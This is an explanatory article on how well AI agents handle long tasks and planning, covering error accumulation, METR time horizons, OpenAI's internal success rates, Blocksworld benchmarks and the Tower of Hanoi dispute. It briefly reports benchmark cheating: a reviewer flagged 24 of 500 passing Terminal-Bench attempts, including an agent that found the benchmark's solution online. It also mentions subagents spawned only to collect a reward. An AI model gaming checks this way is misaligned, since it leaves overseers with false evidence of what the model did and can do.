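Developers now train models inside this loop. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its largest model, each for a different kind of work. Several were trained to use tools, for example to search the web or prepare documents in an isolated workspace. A program or another model scored the outcome, and training adjusted the model using only the tokens it had written, not those its tools returned. The team then merged the five copies into one and trained it on demonstrations.

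On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, the model's success rate rose from 37.8% to 46.1% after reinforcement learning and to 70.2% after the demonstrations. Before these stages, the agent got stuck in 12.9% of attempts, repeatedly sending interrupt commands to programs that took a long time to respond. Reinforcement learning, which had not included this kind of terminal, hardly changed that figure, but the demonstrations brought it below 1%. The demonstrations contained many examples of an agent waiting, and the earlier terminal data had none.

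### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the whole task, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. A 100-step task therefore succeeds about 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and about 90% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find H, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s:

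H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success, the feasible task length H is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and 693 steps at 99.9%. The improvement is less than one percentage point and would barely show in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Modest gains from scaling can therefore make much longer plans feasible.

The calculation assumes that the agent never repairs anything. If it notices and fixes a fraction r of its errors, the chance of success becomes

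[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^t

With steps that are 99% reliable, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine errors out of ten is as good as making a tenth as many.

Much of what agents learn from reinforcement learning seems to be how to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues compared a small model before and after such training in identical situations. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple grid game, so its individual steps were no better than before. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action first, it chose better in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases, respectively. From those positions, it completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained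 version. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when turns were tightly limited, because recovering from mistakes takes turns.

Real errors are also less independent than the formula assumes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, models that answered directly made more mistakes afterward, probably because they had learned to continue text in the way it was going. Using larger models did not help. The reasoning models they tested stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

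Some mistakes can't be repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, 10 of 100 steps are irreversible, and it repairs 90% of its errors on the rest. Its chance of success is 0.99^10 × 0.999^90, or about 83%, compared with 90% if every step were reversible. Recovery also takes time, and repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

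### Keeping track of progress

The agent's history grows with every step, but a model can only process text that fits in its context window. The models in the 2020 scaling study had a window of 1,024 tokens, less than two pages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that accept a million tokens.

Long context windows require a lot of computation because the standard design compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek-V4 reduces this work by compressing groups of earlier tokens into single entries. In some layers, it then uses only the most relevant entries, along with the most recent text in full. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for earlier text.

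Models also have to learn to use long inputs. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that training a small agent to reason over long texts raised its score by 7 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

Even a context window of a million tokens can fill up, so agents keep notes. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has a to-do list, and a separate layer of software controls what the model sees at each step. Other agents replace old history with a summary, and recent methods such as CompactionRL, which *Mosaic* (2026) cites, make this summarizing part of reinforcement learning. The information an agent keeps can make a large difference, as the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups shows.

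A long conversation history can also hinder an agent. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested agents that rebuilt existing programs over many hours. Some agents worked in one long conversation, while others periodically started a new one, keeping the code but not the conversation history. The agents that started new conversations made faster early progress on all three programs. Those in long conversations tended to keep making small changes to the same code with little improvement.

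### Teams of agents

A main agent can also pass parts of a task to subagents, each with its own context window. This saves time when the parts are independent. If the main agent takes 10 steps and three subagents take 20, 25 and 30 steps in parallel, the team does 85 steps of work in the time it takes to do 40.

Splitting up a task well is itself a planning skill, and some developers train it directly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward for the coordinating agent in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model:

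r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term rewards success at the task, and the second rewards working in parallel. The third discourages the coordinator from starting subagents that do nothing useful just to get the second reward. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on success at the task.

The benefits for programming have been modest so far. Lyu and colleagues found that on randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but partly because they did more checking. On one hard task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped after passing 47% of the tests, while a team passed 77%. A single agent passed 75% when given a short instruction to try the original program first and check the results against it. The newer GPT-6.1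 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

### What language models give up

A game-playing system needs either written rules or a vast number of practice games. A language model can propose a plan for moving house without either, even though nobody has written a simulator for that task.

In exchange, a language model loses the guarantee that a plan is valid. Given correct rules for the three-block puzzle, a search program considers only legal moves, so any solution it finds will work. A language model generates its plan as probable text, and nothing in that process prevents it from writing "put A on B" while C is still on top of A. It can reread the plan, but it may miss its own mistake.

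An outside check, such as running a program's tests, helps an agent, but passing it confirms only what the check measures. The K2-Horizon team had another model review 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that had passed the automatic tests, and the model flagged 24 as cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a damaged database. Opening the database deleted the file the agent needed, so it found the benchmark's solution online and used that to finish the task.

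## How much longer are the tasks that AI can finish?

METR estimates that the best AI agent of February 2026 had a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a human expert about twelve hours. Its estimate for GPT-2 was two seconds. An agent's time horizon, as METR calls it, is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

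Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of two broad exams for language models. Everyone agrees that the newer one is harder, but nobody can say by how much, so scores of 45% on one and 90% on the other can't be combined to measure progress. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very weak and very strong models on a common scale.

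### Timing people, then machines

METR's easiest tasks take seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests stock-trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. The hardest take about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt a task as fast as they can. Its length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is ∛(30 × 60 × 120) = 60 minutes.
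2. An agent attempts the task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools. A program scores each attempt, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results on all tasks. One way to write it is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k), where P(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. On a chart with the logarithm of t along the bottom, the curve slides from nearly 1 down to nearly 0, and a larger k makes the slide steeper.
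4. The curve crosses 50% at t = H, which is the 50% time horizon. It crosses 80% at t = H / 4^(1/k).

Here is an invented agent with only five tasks:

| Expert's time | 4 min | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Fitted chance of success | 98% | 87% | 50% | 13% | 2% |

The best fit has H ≈ 1 hour and k ≈ 1.4, so the agent's 50% time horizon is about an hour and its 80% horizon is 60 / 4^(1/1.4), or about 22 minutes.

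A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. A long task in METR's sense resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

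Success depends on more than task length, the only factor the curve includes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If attempts were independent, three tries would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, but this agent could complete only about two-thirds of the tasks however often it tried.

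The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is another sign of this unevenness. If an agent made independent errors at a constant rate, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 of its 50% horizon, or about a third. According to METR's announcement *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about an eleventh of its 50% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 53 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 solved more of the long tasks but was no more reliable on short ones. So even within software, a task's length only roughly predicted whether Opus 4.5 could complete it.

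### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR has changed its task suite over time, so each figure should be given with the suite version used. The first version, used from March 2025, had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, has 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR did not retest the oldest models on it.

| Model | Released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
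|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
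| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | about 16 hours |

The version 1.1 figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 are the ones METR published in January, before it corrected a mistake in the fitting in March. By April, Lee was citing about 3 hours for GPT-5. The same correction probably explains why METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and later about 12.

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty: the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. METR can find an upper limit only by using tasks that a model fails, and few were left. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to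 something like 8 or 20. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates, though less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%, and suggests that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher.

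From 2 seconds to 12 hours is a factor of 21,600, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years. That averages out to one doubling every six months or so, but the pace seems to have picked up:

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold in a year. Doubling every 131 days means growing about sevenfold, and doubling every 89 days about seventeenfold. METR notes that the change of tasks accounts for some of the faster growth. With the new suite, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

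The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also found a speedup in several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that those measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. One forecaster, in *METR Time Horizons*, expected the pace to fall back during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow tenfold at little cost.

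METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

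The full title of METR's report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and cost is one reason. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find a good programmer who was free for a month. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having specialists attempt 50 32-hour tasks twice each would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. Already in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates of the "human time" for the other 26.

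### Whose hours, and which tasks?

The people METR times are skilled but have never seen the project before. An employee who knows the code and remembers last month's discussion of it may need far less time for the same job. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

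The tasks are also nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the length of task that AI can finish varies by field. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon were 10 hours in one field, it could be a few minutes in another.

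Finally, each task comes with complete instructions and an automatic test of success. METR's own studies found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running the test. A program may pass every test and still be too badly written to use.

In *Against the METR graph*, the essayist Nathan Witkin thinks the differences METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work invalidate the whole exercise. The tasks involve no other agents, few involve a scarce resource or punish a single mistake, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. When METR scored its original tasks for messiness, no model then available succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

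The 30% figure is for models from early 2025 and is no guide to current ones. The list is less dated because it describes the tasks rather than the models. It also roughly covers how strategic planning differs from a block puzzle. An agent with a twelve-hour horizon can finish a long, well-specified piece of work, which almost no program could do in 2019. The twelve-hour figure is much weaker evidence about running a shop, where competitors react and a bad order uses up the cash.

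Witkin also criticizes the measurements. About a third of HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the original 170 tasks, has solutions on the public web, so models may have seen them in training. Of the HCAST task families METR used, he could identify 35; 11 had public solutions, and the tasks themselves were public in another 10. The human times come from 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by people METR's staff mostly knew through work. METR paid them by the hour, which Witkin argues rewarded them for being slow.

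The point about pay is weaker than it looks because, by Witkin's own account, participants also got bonuses for finishing and for being the fastest. For someone earning $100 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, dawdling for an extra hour brought in $100, while being the fastest brought in $400. The small and unusual sample is a real weakness, but mainly for the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

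*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. An error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. The reanalysis could not test for this without more data.

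The trend could also be distorted if newer models have memorized more solutions than older ones. METR's suite alone can't rule that out, so evidence from private work is valuable.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos Preview result, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects instead that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar, and that reliability is the main problem with these systems. Whether 50% is enough depends on the job. It can be enough when a test reveals failures immediately and trying again is easy, but it is far too low for steering a ship. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

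Reliability has improved a great deal, at least at the 80% level. The best published 80% horizon in late 2025 was about half an hour. Mythos Preview's was about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam, who is otherwise a critic of the chart. The two figures come from different versions of the suite, but that could hardly explain an eightfold difference.

### What happens at work

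In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed at tasks that its own researchers give them. No public solutions exist for most of this work, and much of it is messy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November gives these estimates of unaided success:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

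Success rates for different kinds of work vary widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader groups of tasks, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

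Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when a number goes wrong, while serving code has to fit into a large system with many requirements that nobody has written down in one place. That may explain the difference, but monitoring jobs may also be shorter, and the published rates don't separate the kind of work from its length.

*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's first report on the subject, published in September, explains that the early estimates came from records of agents at work, not from benchmarks. An AI classifier read the records and judged whether each task had succeeded. The time a person would have needed was also an estimate, and OpenAI left out cases with an unclear outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The researchers also did most of the high-level planning,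 which made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale for the same period are 33 and 41 times as long. By this standard, the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high.

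Those multiples rely on Naam's benchmark figures, which are extrapolated rather than measured. He starts from a general index of AI ability and uses the rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index doubles the 80% horizon. METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That comparison is also rough, because it compares an Anthropic model from the spring with OpenAI's agents in the autumn.

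METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR uses the time a capable person new to the work would need, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own staff would take, a task it lists at 16 minutes could take METR's testers two hours and 40 minutes. At a factor of ten, Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. Vague instructions and stricter judgments of success could plausibly explain the rest. Having METR's testers attempt a sample of OpenAI's tasks would settle how much each factor contributes, but nobody has done this.

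The two data sets measure related things on different scales. METR measures how difficult a task an agent can complete from a fixed set of clean tasks. OpenAI records how often agents finish the tasks its researchers chose to give them each month. Naam is right that readers should not equate twelve benchmark hours with twelve hours of a researcher's work, but METR's chart could still be accurate for the tasks it covers.

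His second claim, that the gap is widening, matters more for forecasts. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which exponential growth would soon make up if real work improved as fast as the benchmark. OpenAI's table allows a rough check. Placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is one doubling every five months, compared with one every three to four months on METR's benchmark, depending on the starting year.

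On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Both values lie far outside the range of task lengths in the table, so their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. But Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's suite a year earlier.

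Both calculations assume that the work stayed the same, and OpenAI warns that it may not have. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder jobs that would take a person just as long, so the success rates would understate the progress. Researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and stopped delegating the others, which would make agents look better than they are. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem but leaves out most of what makes the work hard.

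## How well does AI plan when the rules are known?

When a puzzle comes with complete rules, the best language models now plan about as well as specialized planning software. In mid-2024, the best models still failed more than a third of puzzles with five blocks or fewer. Language models have also improved quickly at chess, but the strongest still play far below grandmaster level.

### A problem with four blocks

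The three-block puzzle described earlier belongs to a family called Blocksworld. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains, the solver has four actions and can hold only one block at a time:

| Action | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on X; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
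| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y |

Here is a problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), with simpler names for the blocks. A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. D stands alone. The goal is to have D on C and A on B. This plan works:

1. Unstack A from B and put it down.
2. Unstack B from C and put it down.
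3. Pick up D and stack it on C.
4. Pick up A and stack it on B.

That makes eight actions, and no shorter plan exists. A has to move twice, first to get out of B's way and then to return, and B and D each have to move once. Every move takes two actions.

A checking program keeps a list of facts, such as "A is on B" and "the hand is empty". Before each action, it checks that the list contains every condition the action requires, and rejects the plan if one is missing. Otherwise it updates the list and moves to the next action. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is in the list. A plan that began with "unstack B from C" would fail immediately, however sensible it sounded, because A is still on B.

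### PlanBench

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University turned such puzzles into a benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022). Its prompts explain the actions and rules in ordinary English. Even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld tests.

In September 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ten ordinary language models with OpenAI's new o1-preview on 600 problems of three to five blocks. They also disguised the problems by replacing the names of objects and actions, first with unrelated words and then with random strings. The logic stayed the same. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, provided the comparison:

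| Names used | Best ordinary model | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Unrelated words | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |

A planner that uses only the logic should do equally well on all three versions, and Fast Downward does. The ordinary models evidently relied on what they had learned from text about blocks and stacking. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the new words back. People would probably do worse with meaningless names too, though surely not that much worse.

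Some of the early failures came from misreading the problem. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reports that models given the original PlanBench prompt often got the starting position wrong, which makes a model fail even if its planning is otherwise perfect.

o1-preview was a big advance, but it did not plan reliably. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. It recognized 27 of them and wrote out a full plan for 54. It took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem, compared with a quarter of a second for Fast Downward.

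The same group recommended pairing models with other software. In one arrangement, a model proposes plans until one passes a checking program. Earlier models had reached 82% this way on part of the Blocksworld test. In another, the model only translates the problem into a formal language, and conventional software finds the plan. Any plan that either arrangement returns is guaranteed to be valid if the formal description of the problem is correct. A score from either arrangement measures the combined system, so it is weak evidence of how well the model plans alone.

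### Against planning software

PlanBench's five-block problems are too easy for current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore tests models on 45 newly generated tasks for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. Others involve running an elevator, delivering packages or making sandwiches for children with allergies. The models had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a program checked their plans. The conventional planners they were compared with, two of which had won events at the competition, had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

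| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The models still solve fewer tasks when the names are random, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized the underlying puzzle in four of the eight kinds of problem. For example, it identified the box-pushing game Sokoban from its structure alone. But the 14 tasks were split evenly between those four kinds and the four it never recognized, so recognizing the puzzle can't explain most of its success.

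Familiarity with a puzzle may still help in some cases. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a summary of Gemini's reasoning about a Blocksworld puzzle with dozens of blocks. Gemini received an unordered list of facts about which block was on which. It worked out the tower they described and listed the seven blocks it had to clear, probably because it already knew that Blocksworld facts describe towers.

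The results varied by type of task, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On tasks that involved coordinating several planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where a plan repeats the same few actions.

The test also suited the models because any valid plan counted, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and built the goal from scratch. This always works, but it wastes moves when part of a tower is already right. Conventional planners remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also typically need only seconds on one processor core, whereas the models need clusters of specialized chips. With similar computing power, the planners might well have outperformed the models.

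The comparison includes no models released after February 2026, so it probably understates what the newest models can do. It still shows that language models can plan, at least for problems with complete rules.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) had seemed to support that claim. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, making each one gradually larger. Most of the argument since then has been about two of them, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing.

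In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg. Then the largest disk moves once, and the smaller ones go back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves needed,

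M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1

Three disks need 7 moves, 10 disks need 1,023, and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked the models to write out every move and checked the list with a simulator. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and could write up to 64,000 tokens. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small puzzles, began to fail at seven or eight disks, and soon solved none. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no difference. The researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

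*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the experiment. In River Crossing, the solver must ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, yet Apple counted every such case as a failure.

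Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into output limits. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, more than the models could write. Some models had stopped early and explained that the pattern continued. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain the collapse, because Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before reaching nine disks, and the final list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens.

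Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. A correct program shows that the model can spell out the procedure, but the computer makes the 32,767 moves, so the result doesn't show that the model could have made them itself.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the models reached any limit on output length. Most models had also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. They defended the ban on tools by saying they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

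Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both sides' claims on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so no answer had to be long. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. The length of a solution evidently isn't what makes a puzzle hard for Gemini. In River Crossing, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat had four seats, but it had trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work.

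One explanation for the Hanoi failures is that small slips add up, as in the earlier calculation for long tasks. For a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, the chances would be:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

As small errors accumulated, the model would seem to collapse even though its skill at each move never changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a more careful version of this idea by having models write the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks had random labels so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating small errors would produce.

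A constant error rate can't fully explain these results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, which implies an error rate well below 1% per move, and at that rate it should have solved many eight-disk puzzles. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. The type of error also depends on the puzzle. According to *LEAD* (2026), most of o4-mini's errors in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves, while in a puzzle with rows of identical checkers, most came from recording the new position incorrectly.

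If slips are the problem, checking each step should help, and it does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. It uses separate model calls for each move and chooses among several answers by vote. If each answer were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of nine answers would be wrong about once in 80 million moves. The surrounding software divides up the work and counts the votes, so this is another result for a model combined with software.

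Apple's main observation holds for the models it tested, which could describe a procedure correctly and still fail to carry out a few hundred steps of it in text. The evidence for a fundamental barrier was weaker, and later results count against it. GPT-5, released two months after the paper, produced a valid 1,729-step plan without tools for one of the elevator tasks in the comparison with conventional planners.

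### Chess

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against a program that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the position and a list of legal moves. Even so, models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games and lost 72% through mistakes such as repeatedly giving invalid moves. Reasoning models won 45%, and only o3 at medium effort won every game.

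Chess ratings make it possible to compare models with people. A player rated R should average this score against an opponent rated R′, counting a draw as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

Kolasani and colleagues estimated o3's chess rating at low reasoning effort to be about 758 on chess.com's scale, a little above the average player there.

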